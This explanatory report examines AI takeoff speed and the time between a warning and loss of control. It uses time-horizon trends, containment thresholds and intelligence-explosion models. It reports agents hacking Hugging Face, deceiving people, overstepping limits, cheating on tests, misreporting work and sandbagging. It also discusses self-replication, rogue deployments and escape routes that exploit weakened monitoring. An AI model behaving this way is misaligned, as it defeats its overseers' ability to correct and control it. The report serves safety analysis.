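# Takeoff speed and the time between a warning and a catastrophe

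## What takeoff speed means and why warning time depends on it

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff speed* is the amount of calendar time this takes, given a stated start and end. It matters because it affects how much time people would have to correct a mistake. Suppose a developer testing a new system finds that it breaks into other computers whenever it cannot finish a task by permitted means. This system is too weak to do lasting harm, but a later one with the same tendency may not be. People would need to find the cause, agree that it matters and put a working remedy in place before a system that dangerous arrives. A similar incident happened in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview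 with one of the outside investigators, says this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

### Warnings and the point of no return

A *warning* is an event or measurement that gives decision-makers evidence of a danger before it is fully realised. It can be an accident, a laboratory test, or a trend that rises faster than anyone expected. The *point of no return* is the time after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe.

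People may lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI well before any visible damage. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes this loss as happening on a single day, though he expected influence to dwindle over an extended period. That day could come when a dangerous system goes into use, when its training ends, or years earlier. In one of his scenarios, a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, uses no force. It only has to persuade the people in power that its safety training worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Once critics have lost that argument, the system's position improves with time.

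The *warning interval* runs from the first warning to the point of no return. The *response time* runs from a warning to a countermeasure that works, and it includes noticing the evidence, agreeing on what it means, deciding what to do and carrying it out. A *usable warning* needs an interval longer than the response time and evidence clear enough to act on. For example, a test result might give a correct warning eleven months before the point of no return. If researchers need two months to confirm the result, governments need another nine to agree on a rule and companies need three more to comply, the response takes fourteen months and arrives too late, even though the warning came fairly early. Even a ten-year interval is of little use if half the experts think the evidence comes from a fault in the test.

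Takeoff speed affects warning time because a danger tends to become visible at one level of AI capability and unstoppable at a higher one. The faster AI moves from the first level to the second, the less time there is between them. There is no similar reason to expect institutions to respond faster, unless they prepare in advance or find ways to use AI in the response.

### How researchers have defined takeoff speed

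The best-known scale, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), measures the time from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used different ranges. Their fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days and their slow one years or decades, so a six-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and fast on theirs.

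The start and end of the period are as hard to define as the labels. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and "superintelligence" slippery terms. She observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

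Forecasts also depend on where the measurement of takeoff starts and ends. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave about a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks to 100% in under three years, assuming AGI arrived by 2100. When he counted from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development instead, he gave about a 30% chance. These estimates are from 2023 and are now old, but they can still be compared because they come from the same person with the same view of the world, and differ only in where the count starts and ends.

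Other definitions are based on economic growth and use the *doubling time*, which is the time a growing quantity takes to double. At a constant yearly growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 3% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. At 5% it doubles in 14 years, and at 20% in a little under four.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) gave "slow takeoff" a testable definition based on doubling times. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So in a slow takeoff, people live through several years of growth without modern precedent before the first year in which output doubles. If output grows at only 3% a year until then,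 takeoff is fast. In a slow takeoff, the same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. A ratio is attractive because nobody has to choose a start and an end. His alternative, the number of years between 5% and 20% growth, is easier to picture, but he concedes that both thresholds are fairly arbitrary.

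*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and shows that a takeoff can count as fast under Christiano's test even if AI grows at a constant rate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output then grows by about 3% in the first year and by 4%, 7%, 19% and 58% in the next four. The first one-year doubling begins about four and a half years in, and output rises by only two thirds over the four years before it. This takeoff counts as fast because the AI part is too small to noticeably affect total output until near the end.

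The test also doesn't fit every catastrophe scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI catastrophe, replied to Christiano that in his main scenario growth stays at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. People would then never see a one-year doubling, and they would get no warning from economic data.

Takeoff speed is also distinct from *timelines*, which are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Someone can expect AGI in three years and still expect the takeoff to last thirty. But the two are related. Davidson points out that, for a fixed difficulty of building AGI, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up the work. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a case for accepting an earlier start in exchange for a slower takeoff, on the grounds that time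 during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it.

### Speed and continuity

People often treat the two adjectives in that last title, "slow" and "continuous", as if they meant the same thing. Speed concerns how much calendar time progress takes. Progress is *continuous* if each level of capability follows a slightly lower one, at whatever pace. A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, where each point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

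All four combinations are possible. World output since 1913 has been slow and continuous. In the figures Davidson uses, each of the last five doublings took between 15 and 31 years, and none was more than 1.7 times as fast as the one before. Davidson's forecast for AI would be fast and continuous, going from 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years with no single leap.

Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* cites nuclear weapons and the early performance of aircraft as fast discontinuities, sharp jumps that came from insight into fairly simple physics. The essay contrasts these with the world economy and the abilities of computers, which depend on many components and have never jumped in the same way.

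Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, found something close to a slow but discontinuous takeoff in estimates of ancient world output. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, when every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000. That was a sharp break from the past, and it counts as fast by the logic of Christiano's test, but it was slow in the sense that it lasted about forty generations. The estimates for that era are sparse, so the apparent break may have been a steep but smooth acceleration.

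How often technology jumps depends partly on what counts as a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large jumps in existing trends are rare, and it treats separately the cases where a new kind of thing appears and its measure rises above zero for the first time. Continuous progress matters for warnings because weaker systems might reveal a danger before stronger ones make it serious. The speed of that progress determines how long people then have to respond.

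### Capability and its effects on the world

Davidson also separates *capability takeoff*, the speed at which AI systems become more capable, from *impact takeoff*, the speed at which they change the world. He suggests that impact takeoff starts when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output and ends when it sets off a transition as large as the industrial revolution, for instance by multiplying the rate of economic growth by ten. He tracks capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year. This share can't be observed directly, so he estimates it with his model.

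Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. Regulation and caution might keep very capable systems out of the economy at first and then release them over decades, so that a fast capability takeoff led to a slow impact takeoff. Or regulation might keep AI's economic effect close to zero until a misaligned system seized power by force, and then the whole impact would arrive at once. Physical limits can also restrict the impact. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited intellectual labour raises output only about fourfold while equipment and technology stay fixed.

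Economic signs are a flawed warning because they lag. Companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors before a new capability shows up in output. Kokotajlo argues that a political or military takeover could need less time and fewer copies of the system, so the point of no return might pass before growth changed at all. He compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. A commenter objected that signs of faster growth were already visible by 1700, since Britain's population had grown by 0.39% a year from 1500, against 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought. But the argument about lags does not depend on it, and he claimed only that the order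 of events is uncertain.

Cotra prefers to measure AI's effects by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, AI improves enormously in software within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions follow almost at once. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical side of its own production, and outsiders see changes in factories and machines earlier.

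People who want earlier signs than these must measure the systems themselves. One common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. If a one-hour horizon has a doubling time of six months, it reaches eight hours after a year and a half. The figure depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software work whose results are easy to check. That forecast does not apply to work in which errors are hard to spot.

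### Why a short interval matters even when warnings are plentiful

More warnings do not lengthen the interval between the first warning and the point of no return. If that interval is six months and a response takes a year, even the first warning comes too late, and weekly warnings after it leave still less time. Repeated warnings can help people notice the danger and agree to act sooner, but they do much less to speed up the work that follows, such as developing a safety method, testing it and getting every developer to adopt it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to help in two ways. Researchers could study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable, and public concern could spread until the total effort was perhaps hundreds of times greater than before. Both effects take time to build up. Forethought's *Preparing for the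 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that in a fast takeoff people would lose the chance of "slow trial and error", which is how institutions normally arrive at rules that work. If a response takes a year, an interval of eighteen months leaves time for only one attempt.

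## Calculating the time between a warning and loss of control

A simple formula for the warning interval uses two capability levels and a rate of improvement. At the lower level, the *detection threshold*, a system is capable enough for its misalignment to show in tests or ordinary use. At the higher level, the *containment threshold*, people could no longer contain a misaligned system. It might, for example, copy itself to computers its developer does not control and keep running there.

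Let D be the capability at the detection threshold, C the capability at the containment threshold and d the doubling time. The number of doublings between the thresholds is log₂(C/D), so

warning interval = d × log₂(C/D)

A warning is usable only if the time between it and loss of control is longer than the response time. This interval is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the thresholds. It grows by only one doubling time if the containment threshold is twice as high as estimated, but shrinks by half if the doubling time is half as long as estimated.

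### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment becomes detectable in systems with a time horizon of one hour, and that people can no longer contain a misaligned system once its horizon reaches 128 hours, or about three working weeks. The horizon then doubles seven times between the two thresholds. Suppose also that a response takes 24 months.

At a doubling time of seven months, the interval is 49 months, and people finish the response with about two years to spare. At four months, the interval is 28 months, and they have four months to spare. At 89 days, the interval is about 20 months, and they finish about four months too late. They finish just in time if the doubling time is about 104 days.

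The doubling time might also shrink, because AI systems can help with AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of such help. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The second then takes 3.2 months, the third about 2.6 and the seventh only about one. All seven take about 16 months, which is eight months less than the response takes. More doublings would add little time, since even an endless series would take only 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months. On these assumptions, no containment threshold is high enough to leave time for a 24-month response.

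### Incidents that come at random

The formula gives the time available if people notice misalignment as soon as it becomes detectable. In practice they may have to wait for an incident. If incidents occur at random, at an average of one every four months, the chance of seeing none in t months, and so getting no warning, is e^(−t/4). This is about 47% for an interval of three months and under 0.1% for 28 months.

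But an incident also has to come early enough. If the interval is 28 months and the response takes 24, the first incident has to occur within the first four months, which has about a 63% chance of happening. In the other 37% of cases, people would almost certainly see incidents, quite possibly several, but all of them would come too late. With a 49-month interval, the first incident can come at any time in the first 25 months, and the chance rises to 99.8%. With a 20-month interval, the chance is zero because the response takes longer than the interval.

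A constant rate is unrealistic, mainly because incidents should become more common as companies run more AI systems and give them longer tasks and more access. Suppose the 28-month interval still contains seven incidents on average, but their rate doubles every four months, as capability does. About half of them then fall in the last four months, and the chance of one in the first four months drops from 63% to about 5%. There would still be plenty of warnings, but nearly all of them would come too late for a 24-month response.

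Incidents also cluster because copies of the same model share the same faults, so the swarm of agents that hacked Hugging Face is closer to one warning than to hundreds. After an incident, developers usually fix the fault they found, which can lower the rate of incidents for a while even if the underlying cause remains. If systems get better at hiding what they do, people could see fewer incidents even as the danger grows.

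### How fast METR's time horizon has grown

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI models improve at long tasks. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It also has AI agents attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

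The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon doesn't mean a model has the same chance of success on every task of that length. METR had put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

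*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, from a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for an early version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three and a half hours for GPT-5 and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

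METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026 and kept adding models, but the longer-term trends barely changed. Poleg, who charts METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

The estimated doubling time is shorter when the count starts later. Shrinking doublings would produce this pattern, as in the last case of the worked example, but the choice of tasks also affects the estimate. On the older set of tasks, METR had found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, instead of 89, for mostly the same models. Seven doublings take 25 months at 109 days each and 20 months at 89, so changing the tasks is enough to determine whether a 24-month response arrives in time. METR also fitted a curve with ever-shorter doublings to the models released up to March 2025, but a constant doubling time fitted much better. That comparison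 is now old and leaves out most of the period in which AI might have sped up its own development.

### Competing estimates of the pace

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has applied the same method to cybersecurity, measuring the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for tasks completed with 80% reliability was every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

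The research firm Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a slower pace. Offensive cyber skills had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software, *METR Time Horizons* estimates from METR's data on recent models a doubling about every three and a half months, or about a tenfold increase each year. Seven such doublings take 24.5 months, almost exactly as long as the response in the example.

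| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time | Seven doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software, 50% success, since 2019 | 196 days | 45 months |
| METR | Software, 50% success, since 2023 | 131 days | 30 months |
| METR | Software, 50% success, since 2024 | 89 days | 20 months |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software, 80% success, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 29 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber, 80% success | 8 months | 56 months |
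| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber, 80% success, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 33 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 69 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 40 months |

The first row gives 45 months and the worked example gives 49 because METR rounds 196 days to seven months. Most of these intervals are longer than 24 months, but several are longer by less than a year, and the estimates with the latest starting dates tend to be the shortest.

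METR published its newest results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful.

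Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He points out that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark the answers. He also writes that the length of research task AI could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

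*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives other OpenAI figures that show faster growth at lower reliability. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By the autumn, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At that modest success rate, the horizon had more than doubled in about eight months or less. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not account for all of the increase.

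The two findings are compatible, because an agent can succeed more often at long tasks without becoming dependable at short ones. The success rate that matters for containment depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A low success rate may be enough if the system can try many times without anyone noticing. But if one failed attempt would expose it, the success rate has to be very high, and Naam's slower trend is the better guide.

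### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and a few more successes or failures can change the estimate a lot.

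Long tasks are also scarce. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon is well below the 16-hour limit, the uncertainty ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. That is about two doublings, or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

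AISI has run into the same problem. Its longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable across models, but it makes every model look weaker than it is.

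Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited faults in the tests or broke the rules of a task more often than any other public model that METR had run on the same software. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts.

In the worked example, the containment threshold is 128 hours, three doublings above the 16-hour limit. People relying on this measure could follow the first four doublings but would have to extrapolate the last three, which are closest to loss of control.

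### What is known about the detection threshold

Nobody has located either threshold on a scale of time horizons, but AI has clearly passed the detection threshold for some kinds of misalignment. The broadest evidence comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. For this report, METR got access to the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally but have not released, and to private information about how the companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

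How much this counts as a warning depends on how closely cheating is related to power-seeking. A system that cheats on a task has shown that it will ignore what its users want to get a result, but not that it would seek power or resist being switched off. People who think that cheating grows into power-seeking as systems improve will say that the warning interval has begun, while those who think cheating is a side effect of training that better training would remove may say it has not.

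Researchers test models in artificial situations called honeypots, which give a model an apparent chance to misbehave. AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, and its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that they disagreed over whether the results of such tests mean much. A honeypot result might therefore come early but be too unclear for people to act on.

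Detection could also fail because a model *sandbags*, which means it deliberately does worse on a test to hide what it can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that some models could do this when researchers told them to, but that none had yet done so unprompted. AISI tried to detect sandbagging by reading what a model wrote and by looking for signs of deception in its internal activity. The second method worked well on small models, but both became less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. One possible reason is that models make more honest mistakes on harder tasks, and a monitor can confuse these with deliberate ones.

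Outside evaluations do not always test for misalignment. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and tests. METR had access for ten business days and studied how much the model might speed up AI research, but did not assess the model's alignment. Such an evaluation can show how fast capability is approaching the containment threshold, but it would not necessarily reveal whether the model has aims that make containment necessary.

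### What is known about the containment threshold

A system would be hard to contain if it could *self-replicate*, or make working copies of itself on other computers. AISI's RepliBench tasks test parts of this ability, including obtaining a model's files and computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. In early 2023 the best model succeeded at less than 5% of the tasks that AISI tracks over time. By the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones.

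This was a large improvement in a little over two years, but a model that scores 60% on these tasks would have a much lower chance of escaping, because it would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, for instance, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents, and AISI judged that the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Failure on RepliBench is therefore more informative than success. AISI says that a model that cannot do all of the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all would be able to replicate.

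Models have improved much since then. AISI also tests whether they can attack a simulated computer network from start to finish. In the Trends Report, success rates were low beyond the easiest of the first three stages on one such network. In 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed attacks on both of AISI's networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-protected company. But AISI had already reported worse results for an earlier version of the same model, so a system can move closer to the containment threshold without a new model coming out.

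The Frontier Risk Report addresses containment more directly, because it covers agents already at work inside AI companies. METR examined the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try something harmful) and opportunity (whether the companies' monitoring would stop them). It was mainly concerned with a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

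METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

METR's report is the closest anyone has come to saying where current systems stand between the two thresholds. It places the agents of early 2026 below the containment threshold, provided that the company is looking for a rogue deployment and gives high priority to stopping it. A company that had not noticed the deployment, or gave stopping it lower priority, would be less protected. METR's forecast of "coming months" is vague, and a more robust rogue deployment might still be stoppable. But if the containment threshold was a year away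 when the report came out, a 24-month response would have had to begin a year before then.

### If the thresholds come in the opposite order

The formula assumes that misalignment becomes detectable before people lose the ability to contain AI systems. Suppose instead that people lose this ability when systems reach a 128-hour time horizon, but misalignment is detectable only once they reach 256 hours. The number of doublings from warning to loss of control is then minus one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the first warning comes four months after people have lost control.

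This could happen if a misaligned system behaved well until it was strong enough to get away with behaving badly. It would need to understand its situation and tell tests from real use. AISI says that advanced models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

So far, AI agents have cheated and overreached openly enough for METR to document it, while they still could not sustain a large rogue deployment. This is good evidence against the claim that misalignment always stays hidden until it is too late. It is weaker evidence about a system with long-term aims, which would have more reason to hide them than an agent trying only to finish its task.

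### If capability has many dimensions

The model treats capability as a single quantity, but AI systems are good at some things and bad at others. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The Frontier Risk Report found that agents completed some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves.

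A system may need several skills at once to escape control, in which case the last one to reach the required level determines when it can escape. Suppose that, at the time of the warning, escape requires seven more doublings in software skill, at four months each, and three more in stealth, at twelve months each. Software skill would be sufficient after 28 months and stealth after 36, so the time between the warning and loss of control would be 36 months. A forecast based on software skill alone would be eight months too short.

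The calculated time could also be too long. If an AI can escape in another way that needs little stealth, perhaps because a company has stopped checking what its agents do, then progress in stealth no longer determines when control is lost. The containment threshold is therefore the difficulty of the easiest escape route, and each route is as hard as its hardest step. Nobody has a full list of the routes, and a time horizon for software tasks covers only some of the steps.

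One clear sign of misalignment in any area may be enough for detection. Uneven capability should therefore tend to lengthen the time between a warning and loss of control, because a system can reveal its misalignment in areas where it is strong while its weaknesses in others still keep it under control.

### If safeguards move the containment threshold

The level of capability at which people can no longer contain a system depends on the safeguards around it. Better monitoring and tighter limits on access raise that threshold, but they add less time when progress is fast. Safeguards that require a system to be four times as capable before it can escape add two doublings. Two doublings take 14 months if the doubling time is seven months, eight months if it is four months, and about six months if it is 89 days. In the example where doubling times shrink, the eighth and ninth doublings together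 take a month and a half.

One round of improvements to safeguards adds a fixed number of doublings, while continued improvement can slow the rate at which the gap closes. If capability doubles every d months and the capability needed to escape doubles every s months, the time between the warning and loss of control is n / (1/d − 1/s) months, where n is the number of doublings between the two thresholds at the start. With seven doublings, a d of four and an s of twelve, that time is 42 months, compared with 28 if the escape threshold stayed fixed. If safeguards fully kept pace with capability, systems would never reach the escape threshold.

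The best-measured progress in safeguards is against misuse by people. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested, and protection was much weaker in other areas and for models whose files anyone can download. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and the effort a company had put in mattered most. These tests measured how well safeguards hold up against people, so they do not show how much harder it has become for a model to escape from its developer.

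The capability needed to escape can also fall if oversight weakens. Developers now rely heavily on reading the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Some experts expect future models to do this reasoning internally, in a form people cannot read, and others doubt it. AISI lists this among more than twenty ways current oversight could weaken, and says some of the loss could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks it. If oversight weakens so much that the capability needed to escape halves every twelve months, then at a four-month doubling time the interval shrinks from 28 months to 21. A response that takes 24 months would then finish three months late instead of four months early, even though AI is progressing no faster.

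## How AI research done by AI could shorten the interval

In one case of the worked example, each doubling of capability took 80% as long as the one before, so seven doublings took 16 months instead of 28. Progress could speed up like this if AI systems did a growing share of AI research, because each generation of systems would help produce the next one sooner. A sharp acceleration of AI progress caused in this way is called an *intelligence explosion*. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and researchers now have some evidence on how large the effect could be.

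### The feedback loop

AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. This work produces AI software that is more capable or cheaper to run, and the developer can use it in the next round of research almost immediately. Better chips could create a similar loop, but chip factories take years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The paper's 22 authors include Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

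AI already does some of the work of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development largely by itself, up from 1% in March, with people supervising only in broad terms. But the systems still disobey instructions, cheat and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

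### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces new technology, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as people use up the easy ideas. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

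While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Chan and colleagues assume that after full automation, E grows in proportion to A. This is reasonable if better software means that each AI researcher needs less computing power, because halving that requirement lets a developer run twice as many on the same chips. It is less certain if better software means more capable AI researchers, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

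With E proportional to A, the growth rate becomes

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. At r = 1 it continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it slows down.

For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 1, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. Full automation could still cause a burst of progress, because a developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, but progress would then slow.

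### Estimates of r

The main estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

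Chan and colleagues start with a recent estimate that software improvements alone halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability every 4.5 months. The pace then rises more than tenfold in about 17 months. By that point, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

The uncertainty is large enough to change the conclusion. The 90% intervals for r run from 0.7 to 2.1 in one area, from 0.4 to 2.7 in another and from 1.1 to 3.2 in the third, so only the third rules out a loop that slows down. Computing power also grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

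The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. A value well above 1 could mean that something else, such as growth in computing power, was speeding up progress while the number of researchers grew.

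Even a correct estimate of r is not enough on its own to calculate a warning interval. As the ratio of λ to β, r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between the two exponents. If both were half as large, r would still be about 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, instead of 76%. A tenfold increase in pace would then take more than two and a half years instead of 17 months.

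Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both versions exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, and both happen to be about 1.39 with the average estimates. But with the halved exponents, Ord's r falls to about 1.2. His version is more useful for timing because it reflects the difference between the exponents.

### Limits on computing power, data and human work

The equation includes only research labour, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a developer can trust only tests that use at least 1% as much computing power as its largest training run, and that it has enough chips for ten runs of that size a year. It can then run at most a thousand tests a year, however many AI researchers it has. More efficient software does not remove this limit if the developer uses the savings to train a stronger model, because the tests have to grow with the model.

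Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem with the limited data available. As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI systems might find better ways to do this. But some ideas that work well at large scale barely help at small scale, so small experiments would miss them.

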